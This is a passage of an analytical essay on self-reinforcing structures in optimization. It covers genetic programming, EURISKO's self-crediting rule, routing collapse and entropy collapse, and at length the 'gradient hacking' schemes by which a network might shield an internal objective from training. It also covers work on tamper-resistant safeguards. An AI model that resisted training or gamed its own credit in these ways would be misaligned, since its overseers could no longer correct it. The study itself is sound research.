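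Engineers had found that self-adjusting mutation rates worked on simple test problems but failed on complex ones. Clune and colleagues suggest that the simple problems had smooth landscapes, and they warn against generalizing from them. Those toy problems made the method look more reliable than it was. The tessellating hills could instead exaggerate the risk of demons, because DaemonicSigil built in the features that a loop needs.

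Long-term adaptation suffers in Avida. The experimenters cared about it, but selection favoured the programs that were reproducing fastest at the time, so it rewarded long-term adaptation only when the benefits came soon. If this is a fault, it lies in the search's short horizon.

### Inert code in evolving programs

*Genetic programming* evolves computer programs to solve a given task. It produces new programs mainly by *crossover*, which swaps blocks of code between two existing ones. The resulting programs are usually worse. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, Nordin and Banzhaf recorded the effects of crossover in an early generation. The most common result was a much worse program, and the next most common was no change.

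Evolved programs also tend to accumulate *introns*, code that has no effect on the output, such as a step that adds zero. Angeline (1994) argued that introns emerge because they protect a program from crossover. A crossover cut that falls in inert code breaks nothing, so the more inert code a program has, the more likely its working parts are to survive.

Nordin and Banzhaf put this into a formula for *effective fitness*, which determines how many working copies a program leaves once crossover has done its damage:

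effective fitness = f × (1 − c × d × active length / total length)

Here f is the program's ordinary fitness, c is the probability that it undergoes crossover, and d is the probability that a crossover in active code damages it. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.8, a program with no inert code keeps 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 of its fitness. If half of its code is inert, it keeps 0.64. The program with inert code leaves more working copies even if its ordinary fitness is half that of the program without it.

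A program can also benefit from losing useful code. Suppose 100 of its 200 instructions are active, and it loses 20 of the active ones. Its active share falls from 50% to 44%, and the fraction of its fitness that survives crossover rises from 0.64 to 0.68. The loss is therefore a net gain even if it lowers the program's ordinary fitness by almost 6%. Nordin and Banzhaf warned that this can lead a search to settle too early on a short, incomplete solution.

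They tested their account by evolving a population of 2,000 programs to reproduce a polynomial from ten examples. To measure the inert code, they replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checked whether the output changed. For the first few generations, fitness improved quickly and lengths changed little. Then the active code got shorter. After that, total length grew exponentially while the active part stayed small, and crossover did less and less damage.

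When active code shrinks, the solution often generalizes better, but inert code can undo that benefit. Nordin and Banzhaf give the example of a program that should square its input but has been tested only on 0, 1, 2 and 3. If it squares numbers below 4 and returns zero otherwise, the second branch is inert in every test but gives wrong answers from 4 upward. A penalty on length can remove such code, but in one of their runs a moderate penalty removed all the inert code and stopped the search from reaching the best solution.

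The formula explains why padding is useful better than it explains why padding keeps growing. With the same probabilities, if padding repeatedly doubles the total length of a program that started with no inert code, the surviving share rises from 0.28 to 0.64, 0.82, 0.91 and 0.955. The first doubling more than doubles the number of working copies, but the fourth adds only 5%. If protection were the only cause, growth should slow sharply, but Nordin and Banzhaf found that it continued exponentially in longer runs.

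Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, tested directly whether introns cause programs to grow. He prevented one kind of inert code, called inviable code, from spreading in tree-structured programs. The trees grew more, although other researchers had linked inviable code especially closely to growth, which implied that the trees would grow less. Luke concluded that inviable code accumulates because programs grow, and that introns are only a symptom of a more general cause.

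Luke's result shows that a structure can protect itself and become more common without the protection explaining its spread. Inert code still gives protection, because a cut in code that does nothing does no harm. Luke's evidence concerns one kind of inert code in trees, while Nordin and Banzhaf evolved linear lists of instructions, so protection may be a better explanation there.

The same test would be useful for any supposed demon. If a loop causes the growth, blocking the loop should stop the growth. In DaemonicSigil's landscape, one could hold each splotch's strength constant instead of letting it depend on its own coordinate, and see whether the ball still gets captured.

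### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

EURISKO, Lenat's rule-inventing program, gave each rule a score called Worth and used rules with high scores more often. A comment on Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) cites Lenat's 1983 paper on the program and notes that a rule that credited itself ended up with a very high Worth.

The trick works because credit for discoveries is supposed to identify the rules that make them. If 50 rules each make one useful discovery in a night, a rule that adds its name to all of them gets credit for 50 discoveries instead of one. Its higher score then gives it more chances to run and add its name again. As a result, Worth became a poorer guide to which rules EURISKO should run.

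This is a clear case of a structure capturing the search that produced it, without anyone designing it to. It is less clear whether it was more than a local trap, and the reader who raised the example doubted that it was. Once the rule has its name on every discovery, it can gain no more credit. Secondary selection would also require rival self-crediting rules, which EURISKO could in principle have produced, since it invented rules that acted on other rules. But Lenat usually left EURISKO running overnight and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising rules, so no one knows what the rule would have become in a long run without him.

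EURISKO also let its rules write directly to the records it used to evaluate them. A neural network in ordinary training has no such access, because the code that computes the loss and updates the parameters lies outside the network.

### What gradient descent lacks

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, thinks the comparison with genes is still useful. She distinguishes two ways part of a network might resist training. A mesa-optimizer might deliberately influence its own updates, which she compares to cancer. Or some circuits might persist only because they happen to resist being rewritten, which she compares to driving genes. She expects such circuits mainly where training doesn't reach part of a network, or where disturbing them would raise the loss.

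Elmore's main lesson is that *recombination*, the reshuffling of genes between chromosomes when eggs and sperm form, holds driving genes in check. Some drivers combine a gene for a poison that kills nearby sperm with a gene for an antidote that protects the sperm carrying it. Recombination can separate the two, and the poison gene then kills its own carriers. The t haplotype in mice avoids this because an inverted stretch of chromosome holds its genes together. Sperm with the t haplotype swim badly, but it still spreads because it disables competing sperm. Elmore calls recombination "the major genetic alignment technology" and says gradient descent has no direct counterpart to it.

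A commenter replied that *dropout* might come close. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so it would disrupt some parts of a self-preserving circuit but not others, and the parts could not rely on one another. The commenter cautioned that dropout might favour circuits with redundant parts, and thought that nobody had yet seen anything like EURISKO's rule in a neural network.

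Gradient descent's lack of a safeguard matters only if these loops can arise in it, and it also lacks most of what they exploit. A driving Y chromosome spreads by displacing normal Ys. Ordinary training has a single network at any moment, so a circuit has no population to spread through. Training also has no operation that copies a circuit because it is good at getting copied, since each parameter changes only according to its effect on the loss.

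Elmore cites Oly Sourbut's work on the conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent give the same results. If the loss represents the organism's fitness, any such equivalence has to exclude driving genes, because they spread even as their carriers' fitness falls, while gradient descent would push against them.

Inert code also loses its protective role under gradient descent. Crossover cuts programs in random places, so some of the cuts land in inert code instead of active code. Gradient descent computes a slope for every parameter, and adding parameters that don't affect the loss doesn't change the slopes of the others. The inert parameters have zero slope, so gradient descent alone leaves them unchanged, but weight decay shrinks them toward zero. If it multiplies each parameter by 0.99 at every step, an inert one halves about every 69 steps.

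Inherited control of variation is the most borderline case. In ordinary training, people or a fixed rule set the step size, and the network doesn't pass one on. But one parameter can affect how quickly another changes. If a hidden unit's output is multiplied by a weight of 0.01, the slopes for the parameters feeding that unit are 100 times smaller than they would be with a weight of 1. The network therefore partly controls how it changes, though nothing selects the weight for having that effect.

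Gradient descent most resembles evolution in Avida in that both favour immediate gains. Low mutation rates won in Avida because their benefits were immediate. The comparison is closer still if it includes developers, who often train many networks, keep the ones that score well and build later ones from them. This process has a population and copying, so a trait that made a network more likely to be kept could spread even if gradient descent did nothing to favour it.

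## Attempts to build a self-preserving structure inside a neural network

A neural network's architecture and training data together determine the loss at every setting of its parameters. Anyone who wants to build a demon inside a network can therefore choose only where on the loss surface training starts, whereas DaemonicSigil could choose any formula for the tessellating hills.

*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (October 2021) explained why one part of a network can seem to shape the loss landscape for the rest. If some weights are frozen, the loss over the remaining weights is a smaller landscape whose shape depends on the frozen ones. But training doesn't freeze any weights, so the ones that shape the smaller landscape also move, and the landscape changes with them. The post reports an unsuccessful attempt to handcraft a part that would stay stable in an ordinary architecture and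 steer the rest of the network.

### Four ways to shield a subnetwork

The most detailed attempt to build a self-preserving structure by hand took place in 2021 on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, EleutherAI's summary of the attempt, reports neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

The participants imagined a network with two subnetworks, one that does the task training rewards and one that has a different objective. For example, the task might be to classify scientific papers, and the second objective to summarize them. Fixed machinery inside the network would split each paper into a body and an abstract, compare the second subnetwork's summary with the abstract, and degrade the classification in proportion to the error. Gradient descent could then reduce the training loss by improving the summaries.

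For this to work, gradient descent must not change the machinery. Otherwise it will make the second objective easier until the "summary" is the same for every paper, or it will disconnect the part that spoils the output. But the machinery can't block all gradients, because the second subnetwork learns only from gradients that pass through it.

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* considers four kinds of protection:

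- Use fixed parts of the architecture, which training never changes. Some attention layers come close to what the scheme needs, but this depends on which architecture the developers happened to choose.
- Pass information through a staircase function. Rounding a number to one decimal place, for example, preserves most of the information, but the slope is zero on every step. It isn't clear that a network could learn a staircase or keep it, and the part that spoils the output can't use one, since it has to let gradients through.
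- Make some useful part of the network depend on the machinery, so that changing the machinery would raise the loss. The useful part may then pull the machinery toward whatever suits the task better.
- Multiply the machinery's output by zero. This removes its gradients completely, along with any effect it could have on the network.

A commenter suggested redundancy instead. If either of two parts of a network is enough to produce some output, changing a weight in only one of them doesn't affect that output, so the gradient for that weight is zero.

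The post's author replied with a short proof. Let C(f₁, f₂) be a smooth function that combines the outputs of two copies. If neither copy receives a gradient while they agree, C must have zero slope along both inputs wherever f₁ = f₂. When both outputs change together, the slope of C is the sum of these two slopes, so it is also zero. C is therefore constant as long as the copies agree, and their shared value can't affect anything. The commenter answered that the idea didn't require a dedicated combining function, so the proof covers only one version of it. The commenter had also set aside weight decay, which would shrink both copies until changes to them did matter.

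### A penalty that descent removes

Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* quotes an early suggestion that a mesa-optimizer might protect its objective by making itself "more brittle" if the objective changes. The simplest version is a gadget that adds a penalty, by making the network's output worse, when a weight w leaves some value w₀.

Suppose the task favours w = 1 and the gadget defends w₀ = 0. The loss is

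L = (w − 1)² + P·(w − w₀)²

where P is the strength of the penalty. At P = 9, the two terms balance at w = 0.1, so the gadget seems to work. But P is also a parameter of the network, and its slope is

slope of L along P = (w − w₀)²

A square is never negative, so descent never increases P, and it reduces P whenever w differs from w₀. At w = 0.1 the slope is 0.01, so P starts to fall by 0.01 per unit of time. As P falls, w moves further from w₀, and P falls faster. P takes about 278 units of time to fall to half its original strength, but only about 55 more to reach zero.

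Even if the task loss didn't depend on w, noise that kept w jittering by about 0.1 would still produce an average slope of 0.01 along P. Jitter in either direction weakens the gadget's penalty.

The gadget also has to store w₀ somewhere. If w₀ is an ordinary parameter, the penalty pulls it toward w as strongly as it pulls w toward w₀. Both then move toward the value that is best for the task and come within 1% of it within five units of time. P has hardly changed by then, so the gadget is still at full strength, but it now holds w near the task's value instead of the original w₀.

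The tessellating hills can grow because strengthening a pattern also deepens the hollow the ball is in, which lowers the loss. A penalty is never below zero, so strengthening it cannot lower the loss in this way. To grow as the hills do, a structure in a network would have to lower the training loss, which usually means helping with the task.

The erosion can be slow, though. With w₀ fixed and no noise, the time it takes grows with the cube of 1 + P, so a penalty of 99 would last about 333,000 units of time instead of 333, which could be longer than the whole training run. A penalty this large also makes the loss sharply curved along w, so plain gradient descent would need a step size below 0.01 to remain stable. The Adam optimizer would remove the penalty sooner. It divides each slope by a running estimate of that slope's usual size, so even a small but steady slope produces a full step.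 With a step size of 0.01, P would fall from 99 to zero in roughly 10,000 steps.

### Tripwires and long chains

Conjecture's 2023 post also reports failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand, and acknowledges that the failures might reflect a lack of creativity. It argues that ordinary gradient descent leaves a gradient hacker almost nothing to exploit.

One reason is that gradient descent changes every parameter at once. If a circuit makes another part of the network give wrong answers, gradient descent weakens the circuit, its inputs, its connection to the other part, that part's response to the circuit, and that part's influence on the output.

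Additional machinery can therefore make a harmful structure easier to remove. Suppose a harmful signal passes through five weights in a row, each equal to 1, and the loss is the square of their product. Each weight initially falls at a rate of 2, so the signal falls at a rate of 10, compared with 2 if there were only one weight. The chain loses this advantage as its weights shrink, because the slopes shrink quickly too, but by then most of the harm is gone.

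A penalty that applies only after w has moved some distance doesn't work either, because gradient descent responds only to the slope at the current parameters. Suppose w starts at 0, the task favours 1, and a steep wall in the loss begins at w = 0.5. The wall doesn't affect the slope at 0, so w still moves to 0.5, where the wall can stop it. Once w runs into the wall, descent starts to reduce the wall as it would any other penalty.

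Conjecture's argument is about an idealized procedure. In practice, developers often *clip* gradients (cap their size), so very large weights may take many steps to change. Networks can also contain operations that block gradients. A structure might also survive for an entire run where the loss is nearly flat in the directions that would remove it, as with the stiff penalty, which is steep along w and nearly flat along P. Conjecture notes that developers can look for most of these conditions without understanding the network's inner workings, and that better optimizers give such structures less room to survive. It expects gradient hackers to be much easier to make under genetic algorithms, which accept any change that helps overall.

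### Searching for resistance directly

Building such a structure by hand depends on human ingenuity, so a stronger test is to have an optimizer search for parameter settings that resist training. This search is possible because the result of a training run depends smoothly on its starting parameters, so one can compute how to change them to get a different result.

Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, did this with a small network of four layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The network was to start out computing the constant function f(x) = 1 and still compute it after training on sin(x). Each cycle had three steps:

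1. Train the network on sin(x) for 70 to 120 steps.
2. Measure how far its output is from 1.
3. Work backward through the whole training run and adjust the starting weights to reduce that error.

The output of a network with random starting weights began to bend toward the sine wave within 10 steps. After 100,000 cycles of Pope's procedure, the network's output stayed flat throughout 70 steps of training. Pope then trained it for 10,000 steps with a step size 10,000 times larger, and separately tried a different optimizer and a penalty on large weights. The network did not learn the wave in any of these tests.

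Pope at first thought the network didn't learn because its weights were so large, some above 100,000. But it still didn't learn after the penalty brought them down to roughly normal values. A commenter suspected that the cause was the network's *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Pope found that the inputs to the last set of these units were negative for every x. The units therefore output only zeros, and since their slope is zero for negative inputs, no gradient passed back to the earlier layers.

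So the search had found a version of multiplying by zero, which the EleutherAI discussion had already listed and dismissed. The protected layers survived because they had no effect on the output, and a network protected this way can compute only a constant.

The structure also didn't preserve the right constant, because the output still depended on the final layer's bias, which nothing protected. The procedure compensated by starting the output at about 1.68, and the output had fallen to about 1 after 70 steps, around the time the procedure checked it. Pope's settings account for this drop almost exactly. The loss was the average absolute error, so its slope along the bias is 1 while the output is above the whole sine wave. With a step size of 0.01, the bias falls by 0.7 in 70 steps. With more training, the output should continue toward 0, as the commenter predicted.

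Pope began the reverse experiment, in which the network starts out computing sin(x) and has to keep doing so while being trained to output a constant. This would be a better test, because a network can't compute a sine wave with its last layer switched off. Another reader later asked for the results and got no reply in the thread.

### TAR and tamper-resistant safeguards

Developers of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and modify, have a practical reason to want models that resist further training. A few steps of *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove a model's safeguards. MATS, a research training programme, lists a study in which 16 steps undid the best methods for removing knowledge from a model.

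Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this with a method called TAR. They first applied an ordinary safeguard to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, to suppress its knowledge of a hazardous subject. They then ran 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks. In each round, they fine-tuned the model for 64 steps to restore the knowledge, measured how much had come back, and changed the original weights so that the same attack would restore less. A second loss term kept the model's other abilities close to what they had been.

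TAR's results depended heavily on what it measured after the attack. When TAR maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered. TAR eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step when it maximized the uncertainty of the model's predictions instead.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly on each subject, where guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

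| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU before attacks | RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 42.2 |

In biosecurity, the attacks restored about 86% of what RMU had removed, but only 17% of what TAR had. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. A version of TAR meant to make the model keep refusing harmful requests worked less well. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

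Unlike Pope's network, the TAR model still worked, so switching everything off can't explain its resistance. But TAR isn't a demon, because the developers calculated its resistance from outside and nothing in the results suggests that the safeguard strengthens itself during an attack. TAR also protects an absence of knowledge, which may be easier than protecting a working objective.

Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the resistance varied for attacks that adjust only a small set of parameters, and for some step sizes that TAR had not trained against. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* used several case studies to caution against relying too heavily on such methods. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *TamperBench* that comparisons remain difficult because there is no standard test.

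### The 2026 argument from tamper resistance

In March 2026, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* used TAR as evidence about gradient hacking. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on examples with known answers. The post points out that TAR's developers optimized the weights directly for resistance and controlled both the optimizer and the data, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo the result. Either no setting of the weights resists fine-tuning, or TAR can't find one.

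The post leaves the choice between the two open. A structure inside a network can affect training only through the network's internal activity and outputs, while developers can change both of those and the training procedure. If developers can't find resistant settings even with this extra control, a structure inside the network should have at least as much difficulty finding them.

The phrase "consistently undo" seems to conflict with the table, where TAR withstood most 500-step attacks. The two presumably refer to different sets of attacks. The harshest attacks matter for this argument, since a structure that survives only the kinds of training it was prepared for is not generally resistant.

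The second possibility is plausible because TAR is itself an imperfect search. Working backward through 64 steps of training a model this large takes a great deal of computation, so TAR instead computes the gradient at the end of the attack and applies it to the starting weights. This assumes that the attack moves the weights by the same amount wherever they start. Pope's procedure did the full calculation, but only for a tiny network.

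The post lists other caveats. Tamper-resistance methods are young and may improve. Developers usually apply them to a finished model, but a mesa-optimizer might appear earlier in training. According to the post, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) achieved much more lasting resistance by filtering hazardous material out of the original training data. Leaving out data doesn't look like a way to create a mesa-optimizer, though. The post also limits its conclusion to supervised fine-tuning, which is only one of the kinds of training that language models go through.

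In the comments, two readers discussed whether training is reversible, though neither claimed to have a proof. One gave a theoretical reason to expect that it is. Some researchers conjecture that gradient descent with random batches approximates Bayesian learning, in which suitable counterevidence can cancel any earlier evidence. The other reader doubted this and compared training to cooling, in which a material can settle into a crystal form that is hard to undo. This reader asked what loss function would make a network unlearn a general method for modular arithmetic once it had found one.

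### From failed construction to spontaneous emergence

The more likely an attempt was to succeed if stable self-preserving structures can exist in networks, the more its failure suggests that they can't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they can. If a person building one by hand would then have had a 20% chance of success, a failure lowers that estimate to 44%. If an optimizer would have had an 80% chance, its failure lowers the estimate to 17% instead.

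Building such a structure by hand probably has a low chance of success. Nobody can write down the weights of a good language model either, yet gradient descent routinely finds them. The failures at EleutherAI and Conjecture are therefore less informative than the reasons found for them, such as the slope on the penalty, which would also apply to a structure that arose on its own. The failures in Pope's experiment and TAR are better evidence because both used gradients to search for resistance. Ordinary training doesn't reward resistance, so it should find resistant settings less often than such a search.

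But the builders attempted something harder than a demon requires, because they chose in advance what the structure should preserve, whether a second objective, the function f(x) = 1 or a gap in a model's knowledge. In the tessellating hills, any combination of splotches that captured the ball would have counted as a demon. Failed attempts to preserve one particular thing are therefore weak evidence that training never preserves anything it shouldn't.

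The obstacles also apply mainly to structures that raise the loss and need protection from the gradient. At a local minimum, the gradient is zero. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a loss landscape with two minima. At one, the network always answers well and the loss is 0. At the other, it answers well 99% of the time, does something extremely dangerous the other 1%, and has a loss of 0.1. If training reached the second minimum, gradient descent would leave the network there even without a shield, penalty or tripwire. The author suspects that this is unlikely in practice but had no rigorous argument.

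The same post divides all possible gradient hackers into those that sit at a minimum, those that exploit a flaw in the optimizer to avoid reaching one, and those that change the loss during training. The hand-built schemes were mostly of the second kind, and failed because they had no reliable flaw to exploit. None of the attempts tested the third kind, which mainly concerns reinforcement learning, where a network's actions affect the data it later trains on.

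## Self-reinforcing loops found in the training of large networks

Engineers have accidentally created self-reinforcing loops while training large networks. The best-known example occurs in *mixture-of-experts* models, which include most of the leading open language models of 2026. A layer in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a *router* that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. This lets the model have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them on each token.

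### Expert routing

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that the router tends to settle on the same few experts for every input. The favoured experts get more training, which makes them better, so the router chooses them even more. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) had already described the same loop, in which the experts that happen to do best on the first few examples overpower the others and their share of the work grows "ad infinitum".

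The loop depends on the router's limited information. According to Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, a standard router learns only from the experts it has selected, unless developers add a term to the loss. An idle expert might become excellent after a billion tokens of training, but the slope at the current parameters doesn't reflect this. The loss can also jump when the router switches experts. The rule that idealized gradient descent never raises the loss assumes a smooth landscape, so it doesn't cover these switches.

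Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty on unequal use, proportional to the variance of the experts' total weights divided by the square of their mean. With four experts, this ratio is 0 if they share the work equally, 1.08 if they split it 70/10/10/10, and 3 if one expert does everything. Another penalty evens out the number of examples each expert gets, because an expert could otherwise reach a fair total weight from a few heavily weighted examples.

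Penalties like these, known as *balancing losses*, also pull the parameters in directions unrelated to predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried balancing losses of several strengths in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. A weak loss let the routing collapse onto a few experts, and a strong one made the model noticeably worse.

Their alternative gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the bias falls by a fixed amount if the expert was overloaded and rises by the same amount if it was underloaded. Suppose one expert scores 0.1 higher than another on every token. With an adjustment of 0.001, the gap closes by 0.002 per step, so the favoured expert loses its advantage in about 50 steps.

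In a model with three billion parameters, the busiest expert in an average layer received 52% more than its fair share of tokens when trained with a balancing loss, but only 4% more when trained with biases. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also slightly lower with biases, at 7.92 compared with 7.97.

Gradient descent eroded the penalty gadget meant to protect a network's objective, but it can't erode these biases, because a fixed rule sets them and they receive no gradient. However, the biases only compensate for the router's preference. The router may keep scoring the same experts highly, in which case the biases must stay in place to keep the loads even.

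Developers now often combine the two methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that relies mainly on biases, with a very small balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) pairs a bias adjustment of 0.001 with a balancing loss weighted at 0.0001. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) credits DeepSeek with the finding that biases alone do worse than a balancing loss and that the combination does best. The claim that biases alone do worse is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, in which they did better.

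The balancing loss also seems to make the router distinguish less sharply between experts. For each expert, the router stores a list of numbers that determines which inputs it sends to that expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that a balancing loss made these lists nearly three times as similar to one another as biases did.

### Imbalance in the largest models

These remedies have not fully solved the problem. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters, has expert layers that send each token to 22 of 512 experts, so an expert's fair share is about 4.3% of the tokens. Early in training, the busiest expert in the first expert layer received about a fifth of all tokens, or 4.8 times its fair share. By 12 trillion tokens, it received roughly half of them, or about 12 times its fair share. In the median layer, the busiest expert stayed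 near 1.2 times its fair share throughout training.

The loss started to rise sharply at around 16 trillion tokens. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate sooner and cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens. It never found the cause. The imbalance seemed to correlate with instability, but so did rapid growth in the signals passing through the early layers.

Hernanz collects similar reports from other developers. In preliminary runs of the Laguna M.1 model, the experts collapsed layer by layer, starting at about 450 billion tokens, until training failed. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze its router during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its fair share. In a model with about 60 billion parameters, some experts in the lowest expert layers received so little gradient that weight decay shrank them away, and removing them hardly changed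 the model.

The experts also collapsed in early runs of Trinity Large. Its developers then made six changes at once, so nobody can tell which helped. One change, described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), was to shrink the bias adjustments as the loads approach balance, because fixed-size adjustments keep overshooting.

Hernanz's own experiments show that an overloaded expert isn't proof of a loop. Hernanz trained two small language models, using 55 million and 108 million parameters per token, with two optimizers, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Muon. Muon makes an expert's update the same size however many tokens the expert receives. Busy experts should then gain less from being busy, so Hernanz expected Muon to weaken the loop.

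Instead, the first expert layer became harder to balance. In the smaller model, the gap between its largest and smallest biases rose from 0.084 with AdamW to 0.194 with Muon, averaged over three seeds. Early in training, the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share.

The overload seems to have come from the router's inputs. With Muon, they all pointed partly in the same direction, so the router favored the same experts for every token. Subtracting the average input removed the overload and changed the loss by less than 0.003. The shared direction can't fully explain the wider gap between biases, because two other settings produced an even wider gap without it. But it does explain the early overload without any expert having gained from its own success.

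### When collapse does no harm

Collapse wastes parameters, and it slows training when the experts run on separate processors, because the other processors have to wait for the busiest one. It doesn't always make a model less accurate. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a method that spread the work over more experts in a small model that handles several types of input. Average accuracy was 66.5% without the method and 67.8% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. With six seeds, the experiment could rule out a gain of more than about seven points, but not a gain of a few points. Among three runs of the original model, the most accurate was the one with the most collapsed routing, which used the equivalent of about 1.5 experts.

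Concentrating the routing on fewer experts can even be correct. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) used data generated by a known number of simple experts to train a model that had more experts than it needed. Without a balancing penalty, the routing concentrated on the true number of experts, and they could remove the rest without losing accuracy. Balancing penalties spread the work over experts that the problem didn't require.

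Counting tokens therefore can't distinguish a harmful loop from a router that has learned to use the right number of experts. Telling them apart requires a comparison with a model in which the neglected experts got a fair amount of training.

### Actions that a policy stops trying

*Reinforcement learning* has a similar loop. It trains a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each available action, by trying actions and raising the probability of those that earn more reward. Training rarely tries actions that have a low probability, so it gets little information about how much reward they earn.

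A common type of policy, called *softmax*, gives every action a score and makes its probability proportional to e^score. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope that training follows for a single decision:

growth of an action's score = its probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose there are two actions, and the better one earns 0.2 more. If its probability is p, it beats the average by 0.2 × (1 − p), so its score grows at a rate of

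0.2 × p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.002, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.05, about 25 times as large. The reward gap is the same in both cases, so the better action's probability grows slowly at first only because the policy seldom chooses it.

The other action's score falls at the same rate. If we follow both scores, the better action takes about 33 units of time to go from a probability of 10% to 50%. Reaching 50% takes about 270 units from 1%, and about 2,500 from 0.1%. While the probability p is small, it grows in proportion to its square, which is also the growth law of the hypercycle, where an early lead can beat a better design.

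With three actions, the probability of the best one can fall during training, which never happens with two. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is initially about 0.15, so the best action's score grows at a rate of 0.0085 and the second-best action's at 0.0376. The second-best action soon dominates, which brings the average reward close to 0.9. The best action then beats the average by only about 0.1, and the policy almost never selects it.

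The policy took more than 7,000 steps to escape. When Mei and colleagues swapped the starting probabilities of the two good actions, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps.

Mei and colleagues also proved that a policy following the exact gradient always reaches the best action eventually. But this can take extremely long when the policy has to make a sequence of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of situations that the policy has to learn in order. From the third situation on, the score of the best action keeps falling until the policy has made enough progress on the situation two steps earlier.

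The guarantee also assumes that training uses the exact gradient, but in practice the gradient is estimated from actions the policy has tried. An action with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 tries.

A standard remedy is to reward the policy for its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. For two actions, entropy is 0.69 at 50/50 and 0.06 at 99/1. Mei and colleagues proved that this bonus makes convergence much faster, but the policy converges to a compromise between reward and entropy. With a reward gap of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.1 per unit of entropy, the final policy chooses the better action only 88% of the time. They suggest removing the bonus once the best action has the highest probability, or reducing it gradually.

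### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. Each token the model generates is an action. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes *entropy collapse*, in which the model's probabilities concentrate on a small set of tokens as training proceeds.

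Some of this is learning, because a model that has learned to solve a problem should be more certain. The danger is that better alternatives stop appearing in the samples. Suppose a different line of reasoning depends on five particular tokens. If the probability of each token falls from 10% to 1%, the model goes from sampling that line about once in 100,000 attempts to about once in ten billion.

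The same training improves reasoning, so the damage is mostly to other qualities. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that models with more severe collapse were more miscalibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, adds that collapse severely limits the variety of a model's outputs.

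In the two-action case, entropy rises as the probability of the better action goes from 1% to 50%, then falls as it goes from 50% to 99%. This helps explain why entropy falls when the tokens that earn more than average are mostly ones the model already favours. According to the survey, Cui and colleagues (2025) identified this covariance between a token's probability and its advantage over the average as a way to control entropy. They also found that a fixed entropy bonus was not enough to prevent collapse.

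Later work disagrees about which tokens to blame:

- *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* blames tokens with above-average results in general, and reduces collapse by changing how much weight they get in training.
- *UloRL* (2025) blames only those tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. In all three models it tested, entropy fell under normal training and rose when training skipped these tokens.
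- *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blames uncontrolled exploration, which the huge number of possible tokens and the length of the answers make worse.

The *UloRL* experiment is the most direct evidence for a loop, because entropy rose instead of falling once likely tokens were stopped from reinforcing themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, since rewarding only the less likely tokens in correct answers would tend to raise entropy even without a loop.

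*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The paper also found that concentrating training on the tokens where the model is least certain often fails, because this exaggerates the changes in entropy.

### Units that stop responding

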